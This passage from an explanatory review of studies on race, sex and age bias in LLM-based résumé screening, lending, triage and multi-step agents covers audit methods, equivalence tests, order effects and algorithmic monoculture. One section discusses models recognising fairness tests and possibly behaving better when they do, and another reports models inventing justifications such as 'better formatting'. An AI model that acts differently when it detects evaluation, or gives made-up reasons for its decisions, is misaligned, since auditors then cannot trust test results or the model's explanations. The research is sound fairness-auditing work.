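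With yes-or-no answers, only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers say anything about bias. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave 1,396 such pairs. It chose only the white-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether so lopsided a split could be luck:

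(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 would count as significant at the usual 5% level, so luck is not a plausible explanation here.

None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

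Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and suggest that it comes from changes in how companies train models to behave. The gaps are well measured, but the claim of a reversal rests on a single model from 2023. Claude 2.0, from the same year, already favoured non-white people in the tests by Tamkin and colleagues, so the contrast may be partly between companies. The fourteen-model audit also didn't test what caused the change, but it does give an employer good reason not to assume that a current model has the prejudices of a human recruiter in 2004.

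### When realistic details undo the instructions

An office that finds a gap might tell the model to ignore race and sex. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In a simple screening task, the instructions kept racial gaps in interview rates to about two percentage points or less.

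Then they added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer's prompt might. With Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, even though the prompt still included the instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

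The effect was hard to predict. Asking commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

Reading the model's reasons would not have exposed any of this. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Removing names wouldn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers added membership in a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, several models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

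Their own remedy changes the model's internal activity. They recorded this activity on texts that differed in race or sex and used the average difference to find a direction associated with each attribute. Then, while the model judged résumés, they held its activity along those directions at the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, usually below 1, but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An office that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internals.

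These experiments only partly resembled real hiring, since all the résumés came from information technology and most prompts had no detailed job description. But even a few counterexamples are enough to show that an instruction can work in a simple test and fail once someone adds a paragraph about the company.

### Can the model pick the better candidate?

Treating names equally is of little use if the model can't judge applications, and choosing applicants at random would pass every test described so far. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore built pairs of résumés with a known right answer. Using 186 job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé with the required qualifications, then made a weaker or stronger version by removing or adding one to three relevant qualifications, so that the better candidate had all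 of the other's qualifications and at least one more.

They also made pairs of equally qualified candidates by rewording a résumé and giving the two copies different names, or different awards and memberships that signalled race and sex. The nine models they tested could decline to choose, which is the right answer for an equal pair. Here are some of their results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Picks the better candidate | Declines although one is better | Declines when the two are equal |
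|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |

The last column can mislead on its own. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent with equal candidates, but it also declines to choose in about a quarter of cases where one candidate is plainly better. Gemma 3 12B nearly always picks the stronger candidate, but chooses between equals almost two-thirds of the time. Some models invented reasons for such choices, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés looked much the same.

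Pairs of candidates who differed by a single qualification were harder. Across all the jobs, GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 83% to 90% of these pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. The figures somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, which fell by an average of nine points on real résumés from Reddit.

When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, many picked white men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. The differences shrank or reversed for a business role that required German. If an employer makes a model rank applicants it would otherwise rate equally, the ranking may therefore depend on group membership.

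### One applicant at a time or several together

By the summer of 2026, published tests had produced conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier tests, of which two found an advantage for women or minorities, four found a penalty and two found mixed results. Lukk suspected that the results differed because of the format of the question, and gave fourteen models 600 requests for charitable aid. When the models rated requests one at a time on a scale of 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than white claimants, and there was no clear effect for Black claimants.

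Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with open weights (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). For each field, they took 12 neutral profiles from *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of test cases for agents, and presented each profile under 40 names, five for each sex in each of four racial groups.

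The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications four at a time, with ties allowed. Some sets of four contained one profile under four different names. Other sets contained four profiles that differed in quality, so the comparison of names was less obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran call these sets disguised. Across the disguised sets, each racial group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every place on the list.

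The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the gap between Black and white applicants in hiring changed direction between rating and ranking. The gap did not change direction, and the estimated difference between the formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each compared with white applicants, and women with men). Even if there were no real differences, about two of the 36 would look significant at the 5% level by chance. They therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons, and none of the 36 was significant after it.

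### What a null result excludes

A test may find no difference because none exists or because the test is too weak to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran used several checks to distinguish these cases. The simplest was to plant a disparity of known size in the triage rankings and see whether the analysis recovered it. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error that included zero. The analysis could therefore reliably detect large disparities, but not ones as small as those Lukk had reported.

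For small effects, they used *equivalence tests*, which check whether the data rule out a gap as large as a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. The researcher picks the margin in advance and calculates a 90% interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the data exclude a gap of that size. Anterior's five-point check on its prior-authorization software uses the same logic.

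Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as their margins. In the table, a positive number favours Black applicants.

| Black applicants compared with white applicants | Estimate | 95% interval | Margin | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating (points) | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Lending, rating (points) | +0.045 | +0.016 to +0.074 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Triage, rating (points) | +0.003 | −0.015 to +0.021 | 0.090 | Yes |
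| Hiring, ranking, planned sample (positions) | +0.03 | −0.15 to +0.20 | 0.067 | No |
| Hiring, ranking, enlarged sample (positions) | +0.008 | −0.044 to +0.060 | 0.067 | Yes |

The 90% interval matters in the first row because it stops at 0.084, while the 95% interval extends slightly past the margin. The researchers openly report that they enlarged the sample with 3,000 extra requests after seeing that the first ranking result was inconclusive. They did not enlarge the samples for the lending and triage rankings, where the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. Those tests could therefore have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

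A lending gap this clear would arise by chance about once in 400 tries, but a lone result among 36 comparisons has to reach about one in 720 to survive the correction. The hiring gap is in the same direction, as are the results of Gao, Karvonen and Lukk when models judge people one at a time. A slight advantage for Black applicants in ratings therefore seems more likely than no difference, though 0.05 points on a five-point scale is very little. In an exploratory rerun of two models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the hiring gap shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

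When the hiring models made actual decisions, they shortlisted 56% of applications, and the gap between Black and white names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. An interval that narrow is possible only if the models gave almost every profile the same answer whatever the name. Perhaps few of the 12 profiles were borderline, and a name is most likely to change a borderline decision. The housing office would therefore learn more from testing files that score close to its threshold of 70.

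Lukk's original result could still be right too. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran the aid requests through their own five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, although neither was distinguishable from zero. The charitable aid setting or the way Lukk wrote the requests may matter. Allowing ties may also matter, because a model that has to rank equal applicants without ties must favour someone.

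Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases, varying the patient's race and sex, and none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. They could rule out a difference of one point on a ten-point scale for ratings of pain, but an earlier part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. So although neither part found a significant difference, only the result for pain ratings would reassure a hospital.

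### Do models recognise the test?

A model might behave unusually well when given four applications that differ only in the name, because they look like a test. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among claimants. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also contained different stories, it did so in only 2% of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured, so random variation alone would produce a positive figure, and unequal splits allow more random variation.

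As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran included some sets of four applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, with names that all suggested the same group. The models tied these every time, just as they tied applications that differed only in race. A model that masks a racial preference would produce such ties, but so would one that correctly treats the four applications as equivalent. Either way, the ties don't show which group the model would favour if the applications were not equivalent.

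They also showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they identified the obvious tests as fairness tests 100% of the time. They also chose that answer for 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of similar sets that contained no comparison between groups, so the high rate came from the list itself. When the models described the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for 89% of the obvious tests and only 2% of the disguised ones.

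This makes disguised tests much more informative than obvious ones, but also harder to build, because the applications differ in quality and each group must get equally good ones. Vohra and Ravikiran got this wrong in one of their own checks. After they reworded the hiring instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. But in that smaller sample, the applications with Black names happened to be weaker, with an average rating of 2.96 under the original wording compared with 3.39 for those with white names. Once they corrected for this difference, the loss was 0.01.

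### The order of the list

An application's place on the list seems to have affected its ranking at least about as much as the applicant's demographic group did. In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The margin of error around the difference includes zero, so the data can't establish that order mattered more.

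Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for promotions, loans, university places and other benefits. Rozado presented every pair of documents twice, swapping the gender labels the second time. The models chose the first-listed person in 57.2% of cases and the woman in 56.4%. When they chose someone for a layoff, an eviction or another bad outcome, the order mattered little and the preference for women disappeared. Ethnicity made almost no difference in either kind of decision.

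Researchers can cancel order effects by rotating the list, but an office that ranks its applicants only once is still subject to them. If it lists applicants alphabetically, people with the same surnames get the advantage every time, and surnames differ between groups. The office could easily fix this by ranking the applicants several times, shuffling the list each time, and averaging the results.

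### What else a name signals

Names can suggest social class as well as race, which complicates every result so far. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to compare the callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who had chosen it, and found little relationship. They also found that a good address didn't help African-American applicants more than white ones, as they would have expected if employers were inferring class from names.

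That evidence concerns employers in two cities more than 20 years ago, and language models may associate names with class differently. Models also differ from one another. In *AgentFairBench*, one model classified 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while another classified none of them that way. A gap between names could therefore reflect class in one model and race in another. The applicant loses as much either way, but the remedy might differ.

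A name can also be too weak a signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through names, African American dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users from their names only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. In most cases names produced little or no average racial gap, while dialect and plain statements often produced a gap. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals gave racial gaps in opposite directions.

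A model can pass a test that changes only names and still treat a tenant differently because of how she writes. One of the three models never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other models' answers did. For a housing office that reads tenants' letters, a test that changes dialect would be at least as relevant as one that changes names.

Adding more signals makes a test more realistic but harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,484 résumés twelve identities, using names, titles, pronouns, memberships and typically male or female adjectives. Five models, each acting as both an ordinary and a senior recruiter, always estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The adjectives may explain part of this gap, since a "decisive" candidate may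 earn more than an "empathetic" one whatever their sex. In a smaller experiment that kept the adjectives the same, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior one. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

### A pass applies only to the format tested

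The salary results disadvantage women, while most of the recent interview results favour them. Those studies used different models and methods, but Lukk cites an earlier audit in which the same two models favoured women in hiring and gave them lower salaries. A company that tested only its shortlisting could conclude that its model favoured women, and then use it to set their pay too low.

Vohra and Ravikiran detected no change in the gaps when they had the models submit decisions through a software function, as an agent would, instead of typing a number. But the choice of model and settings can greatly change the decisions for everyone. Across the models and settings that Young and Matthews tested, the same reference patient, a white man, received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

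Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and switched reasoning off wherever they could. An office whose prompt includes a page of local rules, or whose model reasons before it answers, would be relying on a test of a different setup. It should run the test on the exact prompt, model version and threshold it plans to use, and repeat the test whenever it changes one of them.

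## Testing agents that work in several steps

A matched-application test of the housing office's scoring prompt covers only one step of its agent's work. Earlier steps, such as the wage search or the summary, can also put a tenant at a disadvantage, and small disadvantages can add up to a large one. If 1,000 applicants from each group face four screens in a row, and at each screen 80% of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 72% from group B, about 410 applicants from group A and 269 from group B will pass all four.

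| | Group A left | Group B left | B's impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| After screen 1 | 800 | 720 | 0.90 |
| After screen 2 | 640 | 518 | 0.81 |
| After screen 3 | 512 | 373 | 0.73 |
| After screen 4 | 410 | 269 | 0.66 |

Each of the four screens has an impact ratio of 72 / 80 = 0.9, above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. The ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, which is below that threshold.

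The multiplication is exact only if each screen's pass rate counts just the people who reached that screen. If the office tests each step separately on all its applicants, multiplying the results can give the wrong overall rate, because two steps may reject the same people. For example, if the wage search and the scoring model both reject tenants who earn cash, the second rejection doesn't change the outcome for those tenants. A harsh early screen can also leave only B's strongest applicants, who then do well at later screens. The office can measure the final gap only by following whole applications from start to finish.

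### A benchmark for agents that runs no agents

Morla and colleagues built *AgentFairBench* to find out whether gaps between groups grow as a model acts more like an agent. They wrote 24 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 medical cases, and gave each one six names, covering white, Black and Hispanic men and women. For each version, the model made a yes-or-no decision and gave a rating, which was a score out of 100 in hiring and a grade from 1 to 5 in lending and triage. The researchers tried five conditions:

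| Condition | What the prompt asked the model to do |
|---|---|
| Direct | Decide straight away |
| Longer direct prompt | The same, with extra instructions to match the length of the reasoning prompt |
| Reasoning | Think step by step, then decide |
| Panel | Play an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, then reach a consensus |
| Information request | Ask for one more piece of information if needed, then decide |

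The benchmark by Morla and colleagues tests different ways of asking for a decision, but not a process with several steps. In every condition, the model received one prompt and gave one answer, without running any tools. A model that asked for more information received none and had to decide anyway. In the panel condition, a single model simulated both sides of the debate. Morla and colleagues acknowledge this and correct an earlier draft that had described the panel as two agents.

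The study collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Haiku and Llama were tested in every condition in all three fields, but the reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only the direct and panel conditions in hiring.

### Why six groups always seem to differ

The most useful part of the work corrects the researchers' own mistake. In an earlier draft, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores for each profile. They compared it with the model's noise floor, the average difference between two runs. The gap was about 2.4 times the noise floor, which they read as a substantial disparity.

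Rolling dice illustrates what went wrong. Two fair dice differ by 1.9 on average, but with six fair dice, the gap between the highest and the lowest averages 4.1. The gap grows even though none of the dice is biased, because six rolls offer more chances of an extreme result.

The same holds for scores. Suppose a model's k scores for a profile vary at random and the names have no effect. Let F(x) be the chance that a score is at most x. The highest score is above x unless all k scores are at or below x, so the chance of this is 1 − F(x)^k. The lowest score is above x only if all of them are, which has a chance of (1 − F(x))^k. Subtracting the second chance from the first gives the chance that x lies between the lowest and highest scores. Adding this up over all values of x gives the average range:

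**average range of k scores = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx**

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average range is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. The ratio is 2.25, so nearly all of the original 2.4 came from comparing six scores with two.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model approves a certain file 10% of the time, regardless of the name on it. Two runs will disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, but six runs will include at least one disagreement in 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ = 47%. An auditor who compared these figures could wrongly conclude that names change the decision in nearly half of all cases.

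The remedy is to compare the range of the six scores with the range that noise alone would produce among six scores. Morla and colleagues estimated the latter from repeated runs on identical inputs. Before this correction, the observed range exceeded the noise floor in 32 of 40 combinations of model, field and condition. Afterwards it did so in 10, mostly ones in which Llama's scores varied so little between identical runs that the noise floor was almost zero.

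Any audit that reports the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of several groups needs a similar correction. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) uses such a gap and checks it against simulations in which every group has the same underlying rate.

### The small effect that remained

The range can also miss a real effect if a model consistently marks one group down by less than the usual noise. Morla and colleagues therefore also shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked whether the group averages differed more under the real labels than under the shuffled ones. If names don't matter, the differences should be about the same size.

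Four of the 34 combinations still showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring: Sonnet in the direct and panel conditions, Fable in the panel condition and Llama in the direct one. In each, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. The gap was also clear in the decisions for one combination. When asked to decide directly, Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names.

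The direction of the difference agrees with most of the recent hiring tests that judge applicants one at a time, and it appeared in both the original 12 job profiles and the 12 that the researchers added later. I would still treat it as tentative because each group had only five names, so one or two unusual names could affect the result. The shuffling test also shows only that the groups differ, not which group differs from the others.

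No combination in lending or triage showed an effect. Those tests had about a 92% chance of detecting a shift for one group of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. The gaps also did not grow steadily from the direct condition to the more agent-like ones. These results are weak evidence about real agents, whose early mistakes can affect later steps.

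### Ranking résumés and then summarising them

Some hiring systems first rank résumés against a job advert and then summarise the top ones for a recruiter. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested the two steps separately. For the ranking, they used four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar a résumé is to an advert. They then changed the names on résumés ranked in the top five to suggest a different race or sex. On average, 46% of these dropped out of the top five.

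Much of this instability has little to do with race or sex. Replacing a name with another from the same group had nearly as large an effect as replacing it with one from a different group, and in one Mistral model, replacing the line breaks with spaces pushed out 73% of the top résumés. But some of the instability is related to sex. In the same model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63% of the top-five résumés, while the opposite change removed only 28%.

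In the summaries, the researchers compared features such as tone and reading ease. Changing the apparent race produced a significant difference in up to 20% of their statistical tests, and changing the apparent sex did so in at most 3%. They then combined the two steps into a worst case, in which roughly 70% of candidates drop out at the ranking and 20% of the rest get a less favourable summary. The evidence doesn't support this estimate, because the 20% is a share of statistical tests, not of candidates, and no résumé went through both steps.

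### A summary that another model scores

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) connected two steps. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one male and one female from each of four racial groups. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth explaining how well the applicant suited the job. For one chief executive role, the same model credited an applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under one name and with "staff management" under another.

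Two other model runs then acted as judges, scoring each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. They read the résumé, the final sentence of the summary, or the whole summary. The results below are for summaries written by Google's Gemma. The last column gives the share of name pairs for which the same applicant would pass under one name and fail under the other, using a pass mark of 6.

| Judge | What it read | Score varies by 2 or more points across names | Pairs of names with different decisions |
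|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Final sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Final sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, they scored some groups consistently higher than others. When they read only the final sentence, the gap between groups almost disappeared, but each applicant's score depended more on their name. An audit that compared only group averages would have shown an improvement.

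However, a real system would more likely pass on the whole summary, and scores based on it were about as stable as scores based on the résumé. The exception was the tenth of applicants whose final sentence varied most between names. Of these applicants, 15% had scores that varied by two or more points when the judges read the whole summary, compared with 7% when the judges read the résumé.

In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the applicant's name made an unusually large difference to the final sentence, running the file twice with the same name did too, so most of these summaries were unstable regardless of the name. An office could therefore find most of its fragile cases by running each file twice, without knowing anyone's race or sex.

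### When several models debate a case

Developers sometimes have several models discuss a case until they agree, hoping the models will correct one another. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three models on two old datasets, one about credit risk in Germany and one about whether Americans earned more than $50,000. After each round, every model saw the others' answers and reasons. The discussion stopped when all three agreed or after five rounds. The study measured how much the accuracy of the final answers differed between men and women.

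In the main example, which used the income data, the three models had accuracy gaps of 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when working alone. As a group, they had a gap of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on how the discussion was organised. Madigan and colleagues call this emergent bias because no single model had a gap that large. But each model alone already had most of that gap, and the sample contained only 488 people, so different answers about five people of one sex would be enough to account for the increase.

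Across 20 groups of models, debate usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly compared with a model working alone. The median change was a fall of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data. Some other measures, such as the difference in precision, grew as much as tenfold, although a relative increase can be large simply because the original gap was tiny. The results show that a bank can't calculate the gap for a group of models by averaging the gaps of its members, but they don't establish that debate makes decisions less fair.

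### Agents that use real tools

The closest tests with real actions vary the agent's identity, but a housing office needs to know what happens when the applicant's identity changes. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) describes agents that carried out household, shopping, database and other tasks while playing 23 personas, which differed in gender, origin, religion or profession. Some personas made the agents worse at their tasks. The crowd-audited atlas also gives the identities to the agents and studies the agents' own choices.

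There still seems to be no published test in which an agent runs real tools on applications that differ only in the name. Morla and colleagues plan to include tools in the next version of their benchmark. Until such tests exist, gaps caused by failed searches or extra document requests will mostly go unmeasured.

The housing office could run a small version itself. It would set up a copy of the wage database and a program to play the landlord, then send each test application through the whole process several times under each name. It would record the final decision, how many documents the agent requested, which searches failed and how long the case took. The test database would need records under every name, with realistic spelling errors, or searches would fail for reasons that have nothing to do with real tenants.

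If the final results differed, the office could replay the case one step at a time. It would change the name only in the scoring model's input, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the score changes. Then it would do the same for the summary and each of the other steps. This is harder when different companies supply the parts, as they often do in hiring, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). An employer that can see only the final score can't replay the steps behind it.

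### The same rejection everywhere

Applicants also go through a sequence of organisations. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, they can usually try another, but this helps less if both employers use the same model. Researchers call this sharing of models *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a crop in which one disease can kill every plant.

Suppose 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same pool of applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that a given applicant gets no interviews is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If they all use the same model and the same job description, they choose the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interviews.

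Using different models doesn't fully prevent the same applicants from being rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. When each simulated employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got no interview from any of 20 employers. Some of these people may have been poor candidates, so the figure isn't a count of mistakes.

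Kim and colleagues therefore also looked at exam questions with known answers. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that grade work against a set of criteria and also found correlated errors across companies, including among the companies' more capable models.

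Shared errors can fall more heavily on some groups. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for a job. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If the models had decided by independent coin tosses, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

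Most of the increase had a legitimate cause, since the post-trained models paid more attention to qualifications and therefore agreed more often. But post-training also made the models about 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. As a result, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. An employer that tested only its own model might see a modest age gap and not realise that most of its competitors had the same one.

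The best evidence from real applicants concerns an older kind of software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Its models recommended against 42% of applications on average. At that rate, if the recommendations were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would get no recommendation, but 10% got none. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none.

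The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, in which rejections looked independent. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the experimenters had made the applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers deciding independently would agree to some extent. Pymetrics also reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor result could affect many applications.

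### Is agreement between employers unfair?

Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out everywhere is unfair even when the system is accurate overall, and *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) takes up this view. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan show mathematically that a shared algorithm can also hurt employers by lowering the average quality of hiring decisions, because they all overlook the same good candidates.

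*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that if a variety of algorithms makes better decisions than one, a developer can combine them into a single algorithm that does at least as well. This addresses the concern about decision quality, but a person whom the combined algorithm misjudges still can't get a different decision elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one job to fill, and found that applicants could also benefit when all the employers used the same model. The people who got jobs were happier with them, because favoured applicants could choose among several offers. The jobs they turned down went to others. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job when employers shared a model, but raised it sevenfold when they chose at random. People with little time to apply were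 therefore at less of a disadvantage under the shared model.

This defence depends on employers having a fixed number of posts to fill. A bank that loses a borrower to a competitor doesn't have to lend the money to someone it has already rejected. If every bank's model makes the same mistake about a borrower, competition won't correct it.

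## What fine-tuning does to differences between groups

Two organisations that start from the same general-purpose model can end up with quite different ones, because each may fine-tune it on its own records. Fine-tuning can change how the model treats different groups. The model can copy unfair past decisions in the records, and it usually fits large groups better than small ones. It can also lose some of the fair behaviour that its developer trained into it.

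### Does bias come from the records or from the original model?

The developer trained the model on large amounts of text before the housing office fine-tuned it on 20,000 old applications, so a bias could come from either source. The *bias transfer hypothesis* is the idea that a model carries its original biases into new tasks. If it is true, a developer could fix the original model once for everyone who builds on it.

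*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes reducing the bias in models before fine-tuning them on tasks such as detecting hate speech. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this does reduce the bias passed on to the fine-tuned models.

Steed and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found that reducing bias in the original model did little to reduce discrimination after fine-tuning in two classification tasks. Biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the differences between groups. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reaches much the same conclusion. But Steed and colleagues also found that the original training still mattered, because simple corrections to the fine-tuning data didn't work on models already trained on other text.

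*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, shows how much the original model can matter. The study used the COMPAS court records to predict which defendants would not reoffend, so the true positive rate is the share of non-reoffending defendants whom the model correctly identifies.

| Model | Accuracy | Racial gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, without training or examples | 64% | 78 points |
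| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 68% | 62 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 65% | 12 points |
| Four traditional models, average | 65% | 24 points |

The fine-tuned and traditional models all learned from the same set of records, so the records alone can't explain why the gaps range from 12 to 62 points. GPT-4o mini seems to have kept much of the gap it started with. Li and colleagues used only one split of the data for fine-tuning, so another run could give different figures. But the test set had over 1,200 defendants, too many for a 50-point difference to be due to chance in who was included.

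### Is fine-tuning fairer than older methods?

Li and colleagues compared eight established ways of reducing bias in traditional models, eight ways of choosing examples to include in a language model's prompt, and fine-tuning on all the training data. Each of their six tasks involved predicting income, reoffending or credit default and measuring gaps by sex, race or age.

Prompting did worst. On average, the traditional methods had a 60% smaller gap in true positive rates between groups than prompting did, and 11% higher accuracy. Newer models such as GPT-5, which the researchers tried on two of the tasks, didn't change this. Fine-tuning removed most of the disadvantage, but it was not significantly fairer than the traditional methods in any of 18 comparisons. It predicted significantly better than they did in 9 of 24 comparisons.

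Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting. Li and colleagues attributed this largely to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When they restored the natural mix, the gap in selection rates more than doubled, partly because the balanced test sets had removed the difference in base rates. The housing office should therefore test its model on the mix of tenants who actually apply.

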